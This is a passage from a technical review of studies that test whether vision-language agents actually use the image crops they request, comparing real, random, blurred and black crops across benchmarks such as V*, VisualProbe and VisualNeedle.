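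Ma and colleagues summarise training by adding up the absolute size of each part over time. The tool-induced share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so they conclude that over 70% of the learning is intrinsic. The 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. The measure also ignores direction. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 mostly reflects the tool's advantage shrinking, so it can't be read as the share of the model's gain that came from learning to use the tool.

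As a control, Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool. When tested without tools, both models scored within one point of their tool-trained versions. This strengthens the case for intrinsic learning, since the models could evidently achieve that part of the gain without seeing any crops.

To find out what the tool does question by question, Ma and colleagues divide the questions by whether the model answers them correctly without it. The tool's advantage is then a balance of four terms:

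G = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm.

Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on its own and right after a call. Call harm is the reverse. The two schema terms count the same changes on questions where the tool was on offer but the model didn't call it. ("Schema" refers to the description of the tool in the prompt.)

Training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer unaided, it got the question wrong 40% of the time at the start of training and 4% at the end. On questions it could not answer unaided, its success rate after a call rose only from 10% to 13%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41% to 37%. The questions the models still can't answer unaided late in training are harder, which holds these rates down. On the questions each model had failed at the start, success after a call rose substantially,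 but it improved little on those the model still couldn't answer unaided.

They also examined Qwen2.5-VL's persistent failures by hand. They judged that the model should have made a call in 82 of 100 sampled cases where it made none. Of 99 cases where it did call and failed, the crop was wrong in 52. In 37, the crop showed enough to answer, but the model answered wrongly. In the other ten, the crop was in the right place, but the target was still hard to make out.

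### Whether tools make new problems solvable

Two runs with the same accuracy can solve different questions. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared which questions Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that also writes code, solved with and without tools. Each agent ran on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text, charts and mathematics, once with its tools and once with a prompt that forbade code. A third model, the Pure-Text Reasoner, was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepEyesV2's training data, with the tool calls rewritten as plain reasoning.

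Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Guo and colleagues open with an example in which an agent, asked what a glove is made of, writes code that only displays the original photograph again, then answers correctly. The text-only model also answers correctly, without tools.

Thyme's 96.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers every question Thyme solved with tools available, whether or not it used them. Thyme solved 16,934 questions but called a tool on only 804 questions, including those it got wrong, so at least 95% of its successes involved no tool. On charts, it called a tool on only 16 of some 7,500 questions. If it called tools as rarely in Yang and colleagues' runs, its ChartQA score stayed the same because there were hardly any images to delete.

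DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, so its results are more informative. Compared with the run without tools, 9.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. On about 28,000 questions, that is roughly 2,600 changes in each direction, with almost no net effect. Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. On TreeBench, a set of 405 questions about objects in natural scenes, DeepEyesV2 solved 168 with tools. Without them, it missed about 78 of those but solved about 44 others, so its accuracy fell by only eight points.

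Many of the 2,600 answers that the tool appeared to correct, and of the 2,600 it appeared to spoil, may have changed because of noise. On mathematics and logic questions, Thyme called a tool less than 1% of the time, but its correctness still differed between the two runs on 15% of the questions. Tool calls can explain only a small part of that difference, so the rest must come from the different prompt or from ordinary variation between runs. Guo and colleagues report that overall scores moved by at most 1.3 points when they repeated the evaluations, but this does not show how many individual answers changed. Running the tool-enabled agent twice and counting the disagreements would show that.

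Guo and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they kept each tool call in the finished trace, replaced the returned result with an empty placeholder, and had the model answer again. DeepEyesV2 gained 1.6 points on V\* and lost 0.1 on HR-Bench 4K, 1.4 on HR-Bench 8K, 2.5 on TreeBench and 4.2 on MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark. The missing result in a mathematics problem could be a calculated number, so the MathVerse drop may not come from losing visual evidence.

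Removing the tool call and keeping its result lowered scores more. DeepEyesV2 fell from 88.1% to 80.2% on ChartQA and from 52.2% to 40.2% on MathVerse. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which names a place to look and a thing to find before any image comes back. That would fit these results. But DeepEyesV2 would also rarely, if ever, have seen a result without a preceding call in training, and that alone could have lowered its scores. Thyme lost little under either treatment, as expected for a model that seldom calls tools.

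### From stable accuracy to "not thinking with images"

These experiments are good evidence that, for DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme on the usual benchmarks, the returned images contribute little to accuracy. The position paper's title makes a stronger claim, though it appropriately qualifies it with "may". As with blanked crops, the scores don't show whether a model ignores its crops or reads them but can fall back on the photograph without them.

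Either kind of model can still be using visual evidence. Mao and colleagues reprint a test on TreeBench in which hiding the relevant objects in the photograph cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.9% to 29.1%. Although GPT-4o is a different model, the relevant contrast is that a model can need the photograph but not an enlarged copy of part of it.

The result also does not hold for every model. Before Ma and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.1% on V\* with the crop tool and 82.7% without it, and 37.7% and 23.5% on the medium level of VisualProbe. When a call corrected its answer, the crop usually seems to have been the reason. After training, human annotators and Gemini 3 Pro both judged the crop helpful in 174 of 187 such cases, against 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. *SelfThinker* (2026) reports that removing the helper image that ThinkMorph-7B reasons with lowered that model's accuracy on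 visual search from 45.9% to 39.7%, while the model the paper introduces scored about 99% either way.

Deleting intermediate images can lower or raise accuracy even within one task. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) describes an object-counting test that removed only the intermediate images and kept the reasoning text the same. Removal lowered accuracy from 64% to 56% when the trace had three images, but raised it from 60% to 66% when the trace had seven. Extra images add information but also lengthen the context, and a deletion test measures the net effect.

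How an experimenter withholds the images also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the description of the crop tool but forbade its use, accuracy on V\* dropped to 57.1%. The tool appears to add 33 points over that baseline, but only about seven over a run that never mentions a tool. Most of the larger figure comes from offering the model a tool and then refusing it. This is why Ma and colleagues use the plain prompt as their reference, as Wang and colleagues do in their tool-free runs. However, a plain prompt changes the model's reasoning as well as its images. A small drop under either method is informative, but a large one needs a second baseline before it can be attributed to the loss of the images.

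Yang and colleagues recommend that every new paper on thinking with images include a lightweight ablation to check that the images are necessary. This check is overdue, and it would be more informative if papers also reported how often the model called a tool, how many answers changed in each direction, and how many change on a rerun with nothing altered. Yang and colleagues also ask for fundamentally new benchmarks and more informative visual tools, since no ablation can show a benefit on questions that the model can already answer from the full photograph. According to *DeepLatent* (2026), many existing training examples with intermediate images can also be answered without them, and so provide no useful supervision for visual reasoning. Its developers tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer each question without those images, and filtered their data to keep examples that require them.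 Filtering test questions in the same way would make deletion a fairer test, and results do differ on benchmarks that can't be solved without crops.

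## Measuring what each crop adds to the answer

A deletion test gives one accuracy figure for a whole benchmark, so it can't show which runs used their crops or which crop in a run affected the answer. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit that measures the effect of individual crops. It covers DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Thyme, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL on five benchmarks. They first compared each model with and without its tools, then replaced every crop in a run. Finally, they replaced one crop at a time and measured how much the model's preference among the answer options changed.

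### Real crops, random crops and no crops

For the first comparison, each model answered once with its own tool prompt and once with a plain prompt that mentions no tools. For the second, the model kept its tool, but each request returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same photograph. The model wrote new text after every crop and could make up to 12 calls. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V\* and on VisualProbe, whose 515 questions are open-ended. The last column gives the share of V\* runs that reached the call limit when the crops were random.

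| Model | V\*, no crops | V\*, real crops | V\*, random crops | VisualProbe, no crops | VisualProbe, real crops | VisualProbe, random crops | At the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 33.7 | 55.0 | 2.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 11.2 | 59.2 |
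| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 8.8 | 50.3 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 0 |

Across the five benchmarks, the tools raised accuracy in 20 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs, lowered it in seven and made no difference in three. DeepEyes gained nothing on any benchmark. Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points on V\* and 21.3 on VisualProbe, the largest gain in the audit.

Such a gain need not come from the crops, because the prompt changes along with the tool. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about real-world scenes, Thyme scored 48.9% without tools, 55.2% with them and 56.2% with random crops. Random crops worked at least as well as real ones, so the likely sources of the gain are the prompt, the tool format and chance. On the same questions, Pixel Reasoner scored 54.4% without tools, 64.4% with real crops and 49.3% with random ones. It seems to depend on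 its crops there, although it barely reacts to changes in them on V\*. In Yang and colleagues' deletion test, it lost only 0.7 points on what appears to be the same benchmark, but it started from 50.0%, so the two groups evidently ran it differently.

On V\*, random crops moved DeepEyes by +0.5 points, which is one question, and Thyme, which seldom crops, by −1.0.

### Runs that keep asking for the right crop

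Replacing the real crops with random ones lowered V\* scores by 60.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 64.2 points for Mini-o3. These drops are far too large to measure the evidence that the real crops supplied. Mini-o3 scores 82.3% with no crops, so it should have scored about that with random crops if it had lost only the benefit of the real ones, but it scored 23.6%.

The model often detected the mismatch and requested another crop, which was also random. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and the average for each Qwen3-VL model rose from 1.1 to 6.5. With random crops, 84.8% of Mini-o3's runs reached the limit, compared with only 20 of 1,528 ordinary runs in a separate audit. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong. Some runs must have reached the limit and still answered, since 23.6% of the answers were right and only 15.2% of runs stayed below the limit.

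The large drops show that these models react to what a crop contains, but a model can recognise a wrong crop without basing its answer on the right one.

Training may explain some of this persistence. Mini-o3's developers wanted long searches and did not penalise runs that hit the turn limit. *PixelEyes* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on Mini-o3's example traces, a Qwen3-VL model repeatedly cropped identical or nested regions until it ran out of turns. Its accuracy on the hardest part of VisualProbe fell from 34.9% to 24.5%.

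Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test on V\* with one change, to separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of missing answers. When a run reached the call limit, they told the model that it had no calls left and had to answer immediately.

| Model | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) | No crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 82.3 |
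| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 82.0 |

Forcing an answer recovered about 70% of Qwen3-VL-8B's drop, 65% of the 4B model's and 20% of Mini-o3's. The remaining drops, compared with real crops, are 18.1, 16.8 and 51.2 points respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that the corrupted runs have lost useful visual evidence. That probably explains part of the drop, but all three models still scored 11 to 46 points below their baselines with no crops, which losing the crops' information can't explain. A long series of irrelevant pictures seems to make a model worse at using the photograph it still has. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports improvements after cutting the rounds spent on wrong regions from Mini-o3's ordinary traces on VisualProbe and asking for a fresh answer.

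The choice of substitute image also affects the score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 28.8% with noise, but 61.8% with black images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model detects a blank image but is misled by statistically plausible ones. However, noise isn't plausible, and it lowered the score as much as random crops did. Scores were lower when more runs reached the limit on crop requests, which happened in 26% of runs with black images, 59% with random crops and 64% with noise. Much of the drop therefore measures how a model handles a broken tool. Other models can handle one well, since those that *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested with black crops still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% on V\*.

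### One crop at a time

The third level avoids the repair loops, because the model writes nothing after the substitute. Wang and colleagues stop an ordinary run at a call, add the marker that opens the final answer, and read the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters as its next token. They rescale these to add up to one and compute the probability gap:

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option).

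The gap runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the right option leads. They read it before the call, after the call and its real crop, and after the same call with a substitute, which is a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photograph. Visual Evidence Gain is the change after the real crop minus the change after the substitute:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_substitute − g_before) = g_real − g_substitute.

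They average the result over three substitutes for each call.

Suppose the question about the street sign offers LOCKS, SOCKS, ROCKS and CLOCK, and the readings are as follows.

| Reading | P(LOCKS) | P(SOCKS), the strongest rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After the real crop | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| After a substitute showing pavement | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

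The real crop raised the gap by 0.50 and the pavement raised it by 0.25, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.25. Comparing only the first two rows would put the crop's contribution at 0.50, twice as much.

The last two rows differ only in the returned picture, so subtracting one from the other cancels the call's direct effect on the answer. This removes any confidence added by the request itself and any boost from receiving a picture, whatever it shows.

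LOCKS is the top answer in all three rows, so the model would give the same answer each time. Visual Evidence Gain measures changes in confidence that accuracy misses, so it can be well above zero even when no answer depends on the crop. It is also measured immediately after the image, so it misses any benefit that appears only once the model has written down the lettering. Liu and colleagues' test had a similar limitation, since it kept the text written after the real crop.

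### How much the crops moved three models

These are the results on V\*. A call counts as saturated if the gap already exceeds 0.95 before the call, which leaves the right option almost no room to improve.

| Measure | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in the gap after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Mean change after a substitute | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
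| Mean Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| The same, in runs that ended right | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The same, in runs that ended wrong | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with a gain above 0.1 or below −0.1 | 13% | 34% | 29% |
| Saturated calls | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Mean gain, saturated calls | −0.02 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Mean gain, other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

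The DeepEyes results show why the substitute is necessary. Its gap rises more after a real crop than the other two models' gaps, but 87% of that rise also occurs when the crop comes from a random place. Wang and colleagues attribute that 87% to the call itself. This would fit a training experiment by Shao and colleagues, who kept the text of the calls, removed the returned pictures and tested the model in the format it had learned. The version with pictures had no advantage on average across their benchmarks.

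The first reading, taken before the call, may also be too low because the added marker makes the model answer when it was about to request a crop. After any returned picture, answering is a natural next step. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar set of three readings in *When Should a VLM Look?* and acknowledge this limitation in their comparison with answering immediately. The problem affects the saturation figures, which rely on the reading before the call, but not Visual Evidence Gain, because both of its readings come after a picture.

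On average, crops helped Qwen3-VL-8B only when it was not already confident of the right answer. In those cases, the crop raised the gap by 0.55 more than a substitute did, which is a large effect on a scale that ends at 1. The content of the crops could also mislead the model. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the real crops had influence but negative utility, leaving the gap 0.20 lower than random crops did.

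Mini-o3's gains are smaller and spread over more calls. They fall from 0.104 for the first call to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for the fourth and later calls, while the share of calls with a gain below −0.05 rises from 11% to 21%. The decline looks much the same without the saturated calls, so saturation doesn't explain it. Question difficulty might, because only questions that the model hasn't settled after three calls get a fourth.

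The two kinds of test also rank the models differently. Qwen3-VL-8B gains three times as much from an average crop as Mini-o3, but Mini-o3 loses far more when all its crops are random and it has to answer. Losing the evidence from individual crops can't explain Mini-o3's larger loss, which probably comes from what the model does after a wrong crop.

The mean gain was fairly stable across four runs with different random seeds. It was 0.063 for Mini-o3 (standard deviation 0.004) and 0.194 for Qwen3-VL-8B (standard deviation 0.018).

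VisualProbe has no answer options, so Wang and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. In runs that ended with a correct answer, the median gain was close to zero for all three models, at 0.001 for DeepEyes, 0.012 for Mini-o3 and 0.017 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, it was −0.033, −0.165 and −0.416. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern as on V\*, which is a fair reading of the wrong answers. But the typical crop in a successful run adds almost nothing, even though tools raise Mini-o3's accuracy on this benchmark by 21 points. A few decisive crops could produce both results, since they would have little effect on the median.

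### Sorting runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues then use the readings to classify whole runs. The rule applies these steps in order.

1. A run without any call goes into the no-call group.
2. If the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the run had a gain of at least 0.01, the run is "Calling Without Looking".
3. If the model went on calling after a crop had taken the gap past 0.95, or reached the call limit, the run is "Looking Without Planning".
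4. Every other run is "Calibrated".

The total accuracy gain from tools is the sum of the four groups' contributions. Each group contributes f × Δ, where f is its share of the runs and Δ is accuracy with tools minus accuracy when answering directly on its questions. For example, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs are calibrated, and tools raised accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points, so the group contributes 0.209 × 36.2, or 7.6 points. Each cell in the table gives the group's share of V\* runs in percent, then its contribution in points.

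| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Calibrated | Looking without planning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 / 0.0 | 72.8 / −0.5 | 7.9 / +0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 / −0.2 | 58.6 / +2.0 | 24.1 / +3.5 | 4.2 / −0.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 / −0.5 | 70.7 / −0.2 | 20.9 / +7.6 | 3.1 / −0.1 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 / −0.3 | 34.6 / +1.9 | 45.0 / +3.3 | 9.9 / +0.6 | +5.5 |

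Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of visual tools comes from a calibrated minority of runs, and they call the contrast with the overall score "the illusion of visual tool-use". They suspect that outcome-only reward is the cause but did not test this.

The conclusion fits Qwen3-VL-8B very well, since a fifth of its runs account for its whole gain. It fits Mini-o3 much less well, because its calibrated runs are 45% of the total and account for 60% of the gain. The tools raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 7.3 points on calibrated runs, 5.5 points on runs that supposedly called them without looking, and 5.9 points on runs without planning. With only 191 questions, these gains are practically the same, so the sorting hardly separates the Mini-o3 runs that benefit from those that don't.

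Part of the concentration also comes from the rule itself. The probability gap is measured against the correct answer, so in a saturated run the model already favours the right option before it crops. It would probably have been right without tools too, so the saturated group can't show much gain. The calibrated group includes only runs in which some crop moved the model towards the right answer. The arithmetic behind the split is correct, but the split does not independently confirm that the crops caused the gain.

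The pattern is similar on HR-Bench 4K. Calibrated runs make up 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs and contribute 4.4 of its 5.0 points. For Mini-o3, they make up 42.8% and contribute 3.4 of 4.8 points. DeepEyes called without looking in 85.6% of its runs and scored 1.4 points lower with tools than without.

As a check that doesn't use probabilities, Wang and colleagues looked for the first explicit answer in the text before the call, in phrases such as "I think it's X". Across DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B combined, the final answer had already been stated in about 58% of the runs that called without looking and about 28% of the calibrated ones. They describe the calls in the first group as performative. The difference supports the grouping, because the grouping rule doesn't use the text. But an early answer doesn't rule out that the model zoomed in to check it, as a person might.

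Early commitment is a modest clue about any single run. About 71% of the three models' runs in these two groups called without looking. Based on the pooled rates, that share is about 83% when the text commits early and 58% when it doesn't.

### What "calling without looking" includes

The largest group covers three different situations, although its name suggests that the model ignored its crop. The model may already have been confident of the right answer, its crops may have had no effect, or its crops may all have pushed it towards a wrong answer. In the last case, the best gain in the run is negative, which is below the 0.01 threshold, so the rule counts the run as one that didn't look even though the content of the crops changed the model's preference.

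The saturation rates for first calls show that the mixture varies widely by model. About 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 runs in this group were saturated before the first crop, compared with about 39 of 66 for Mini-o3 and about 56 of 139 for DeepEyes. The shares for DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B are therefore nearly equal, at 72.8% and 70.7%, for different reasons. DeepEyes was usually unsure and its crops didn't help, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B was usually confident before it cropped.

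Harmful crops are harder to count. In Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs, even the most favourable crop's gain averaged −0.43, so the rule must classify some of these runs as calling without looking. But only about 9% of the model's runs on V\* ended in a wrong answer, and removing them all from that group would still leave it at more than 60%.

For a saturated run, the test also can't distinguish an ignored crop from one that confirmed the model's existing answer. The same ambiguity arises in text-only reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found a strong linear correlation between a model's accuracy and the measured unfaithfulness of its reasoning, after correcting for the order of the answer options. More capable models may be able to answer correctly whether or not they spell out the steps.

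Wang and colleagues go slightly too far when they treat the possible gain from a saturated call as bounded near zero. The real crop can't raise the gap much, but a substitute can lower it. Peng and colleagues, who use the probability of the right option instead of the gap, report a case where the model is asked about the colour of a shovel. The probability was 0.97 both before the call and after the real crop, but random crops lowered it to 0.76, so the measured gain was 0.21 even though the real crop changed nothing. In another case, the real crop did harm even though the model was confident beforehand. It cut off the man in green shorts whom the question was about, and the probability fell from 0.96 to 0.18, compared with 0.57 after substitutes.

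### Thresholds, forced answers and substitutes

The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.01 are judgement calls, and Wang and colleagues varied both. Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated share stayed between 18% and 25%, and its contribution between 7.4 and 7.8 points. Mini-o3's results were less stable. Its largest group changes from calibrated to calling without looking if saturation starts at 0.80, or if a crop needs a gain of 0.05 to count as useful. With saturation at 0.80, calibrated runs supply only 2.0 of Mini-o3's 5.5 points.

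A cut-off of 0.01 is also low for a noisy quantity. The rule takes the best crop in each run, so a model that crops more often has more chances to pass by luck. If each useless crop had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 41% of the time. This favours Mini-o3, which makes the most calls. Peng and colleagues set their threshold by experiment. They treated random crops as real ones, compared them with other random crops, and raised the threshold until fewer than 3% passed, which happened at 0.05. Their scale is also stricter, because moving 0.05 of probability from the strongest rival to the right option changes Wang and colleagues' gap by 0.10.

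Reading a model's answer from its next token can be unreliable. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write in full. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that a reply may open with ordinary words, or with an "A" that is only the article. Its remedy, prefilling, is to write the opening of the answer for the model, and the marker that Wang and colleagues add does roughly that. Prefilling doesn't prevent every error. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) shows text-only Qwen3 models putting their highest probability on the answer to a different question quoted earlier in the prompt. This error is unlikely in a crop trace, which normally contains only one question.

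Peng and colleagues checked whether such readings correspond to actual answers. They took 1,835 calls by seven open agents on V\*, swapped each real crop for random ones, and had the model answer again. The swap changed the answer 33.3% of the time when the real crop had beaten both a random crop and answering at once, and 2.0% of the time when it had beaten neither. The readings are therefore related to whether a crop affects the answer, but even among crops that looked useful by both comparisons, two thirds of the swaps left the answer unchanged.

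Confidence also differs between models, and an overconfident model will look saturated more often. When Peng and colleagues scored all the agents' calls with a single model, the ranking of the seven agents hardly changed, but they warn that the absolute rates depend on the scorer. So the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's 64% saturation and Mini-o3's 21% may partly reflect how the two models express confidence.

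A smaller problem is that neither group screened the substitute crops, so some contain the target and make the real crop look less valuable than it was. This is more likely with larger crops. A randomly placed crop half as wide and half as high as the photograph always includes the exact centre, while one a tenth as wide and a tenth as high includes it only about 1% of the time. When Peng and colleagues used only substitutes that partly overlapped the real crop, at least 95% of their verdicts on whether a crop had been used stayed the same. Replacing the random crops with a blurred version of the real one changed more than 10% of the verdicts, because a blurred crop still shows the layout and colours.

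The two studies use different methods but agree closely on the models they share. Peng and colleagues judged that 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls on V\* were unnecessary or unused, compared with 40.7% of Mini-o3's. Among runs with at least one call, Wang and colleagues classed 90% of DeepEyes's and 39% of Mini-o3's as calling without looking. The match is partly luck, since one study counts calls and the other counts runs, but the difference between the two models is clearly not an artefact of one group's thresholds.

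How far this extends to other systems is unknown. All six models in the audit belong to or descend from Alibaba's Qwen family and have four to eight billion parameters. Visual Evidence Gain requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which Wang and colleagues could not obtain from closed models such as o3. The first two levels require only control over what the tool returns, so a company could run them on its own models. The audit covers only cropping. Testing other tools would require different substitutes, such as text from elsewhere on the page for a text-reading tool, or a frame from another moment for a tool that selects video frames.

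## Black crops on easy and hard search tasks

Most of the null results so far come from V\* and HR-Bench, where a model can often find the answer in the full photograph. Spoiling a crop may therefore change little on these questions, even if the model would use a crop when it needed one. In May 2026, researchers at Tencent Hunyuan and Peking University published *VisualNeedle*, a benchmark of 300 questions about details that are hard to make out without zooming in. They replaced crops with black images for the same nine models on VisualNeedle, V\* and HR-Bench, which shows how much a model's dependence on its crops varies with the task.

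### Questions that one look cannot answer

The curators searched full-resolution pictures of streets, documents, shop shelves, bookcases and maps for small details that are recognisable up close. A detail might be the title of one book on a shelf, the colour of one person's clothes or an object half hidden by another. They then wrote a question about each detail. To answer one about the characters on the sign to the right of a particular bicycle repair shop, the model has to find the shop before it can read the sign. Other members of the team checked that each answer was unique, visible in a close-up and not visible at a glance.

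To make guessing harder, VisualNeedle avoids wording that hints at the answer. Its questions are also open-ended, whereas those in V\* are multiple choice. Given only the question text, the nine models got 32% to 46% right on V\* and 1% to 8% on VisualNeedle.

The decisive detail fills at most 1% of the image in 297 of VisualNeedle's 300 questions, and at most 0.1% in half of them. In a photograph of 4,000 by 2,000 pixels, 0.1% is a patch of about 100 by 80 pixels. V\* also asks about small objects, so size alone may not explain why VisualNeedle is harder.

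Clutter may be another reason, since an automatic segmentation tool finds an average of 352 regions in a VisualNeedle image and 169 in a V\* image. The kind of detail may also matter. About a quarter of the VisualNeedle questions ask the model to read text, and the crop tool helped most with those, raising the nine models' average accuracy by 26.6 points, compared with 12.0 points on colour.

### Four conditions and nine models

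The developers tested each model in four conditions.

- With the question only, the model saw no image.
- Without tools, it saw the full image and had to answer directly.
- With real crops, it saw the full image and could request crops, including crops of earlier crops.
- With black crops, it could make the same requests, but every returned image was black and exactly as large as the real crop.

A model could make up to 100 calls per question, and a run that produced no usable answer counted as wrong. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The figures for the no-tools condition and the real-crops condition are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.

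| Model | Question only | No tools | Black crops | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67 | 16.33 | 12.00 | 56.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.67 | 15.11 | 13.33 | 48.00 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.00 | 13.11 | 13.33 | 36.78 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 8.33 | 17.89 | 15.33 | 31.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.33 | 14.33 | 8.33 | 31.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 10.56 | 7.00 | 28.44 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.00 | 15.00 | 6.67 | 22.11 |
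| Kimi K2.5 | 6.67 | 10.78 | 10.00 | 19.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 5.67 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 11.44 |

On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro depends heavily on its crops. Its scores correspond to 23 right answers from the question alone, 49 with the photograph but no tools, 36 with black crops and 168 with real ones. At least 132 of the 168 questions it got right with real crops (79%) were ones it got wrong with black crops, far more than ordinary variation between runs could explain.

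Real crops also raised its accuracy by 39.7 points over the run without tools. Black crops lowered it by 4.3 points, which makes the gap between real and black crops 44 points. *VisualNeedle* emphasises that scores with black crops are close to those from the question alone. The run without tools is the better baseline because, like the run with black crops, it includes the photograph. Against that baseline, eight of the nine models did worse with black crops. Several of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the pattern suggests that a useless tool can lower accuracy.

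The developers also measured relevance, counting a run as successful if at least one crop contained the whole target. By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 78% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 77%, but GPT-5.4 answered only 31% of the questions correctly. In its successful runs, GPT-5.4 first covered the target after about two crops and then made almost ten more. Some of those first successful crops may have been of little use, because a very large crop can contain the whole target without making the detail legible.

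Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking lost only 3.8 points when its crops were replaced with black images. It averaged 1.6 calls per question, and its crops covered the target in just 20% of runs, so blacking them out removed little useful content. The small drop doesn't show that the model ignores what its crops contain. A small effect can come from poor search on a hard benchmark or from a good view of the original photograph on an easy one.

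Tools did not improve DeepEyes's score on these harder questions either. It scored 9.00% without them and 7.67% with them, so the ease of V\* can't be the only reason its crops add nothing there. The developers did not test it with black crops, and its low score doesn't show whether it cropped the wrong regions or failed to use what the crops contained.

### Blurred crops and crops from elsewhere

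A model might fail simply because crop tools don't usually return black images, so the developers also tried four other replacements with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the tool returned | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The requested crop | 31.22 | 56.00 |
| The requested crop, blurred | 11.33 | 14.00 |
| The requested crop as a coarse mosaic | 12.67 | 17.33 |
| A random crop | 23.67 | 25.67 |
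| A random crop that avoids the target | 10.33 | 13.33 |
| A black image | 8.33 | 12.00 |
| Nothing (no tool) | 14.33 | 16.33 |

Blurred and mosaic crops show the place the model asked for and preserve its rough colours and layout, but with these crops both models still fell back to about their level without tools. So the blackness of the image was not the main cause of the drop. Coarse content from the right place was not enough, because the models lacked fine detail.

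Both models scored 9.3 points higher with random crops than without tools. For GPT-5.4, that is 55% of the benefit of its own crops. Some random crops contain the target, and a model that requests many crops is more likely to receive one that does. When the developers excluded the target from the random crops, both scores fell below the no-tool baseline. The benefit therefore came from seeing the target, not from extra turns or enlarged views of other parts of the scene.

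The audits of individual crops did not screen their random substitutes for the target. This result suggests that the omission could bias those audits considerably against the real crop. The benchmarks and models differ, though, so the bias may be much smaller on V\*.

### The same models on V\* and HR-Bench

The developers ran three of the four conditions once on each of the older benchmarks. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

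| Model | V\*, question only | V\*, black crops | V\*, real crops | HR-Bench, question only | HR-Bench, black crops | HR-Bench, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.07 | 84.29 | 97.38 | 47.00 | 71.00 | 88.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.31 | 87.43 | 96.86 | 48.50 | 84.00 | 86.00 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 31.94 | 86.91 | 93.72 | 52.00 | 82.00 | 93.00 |
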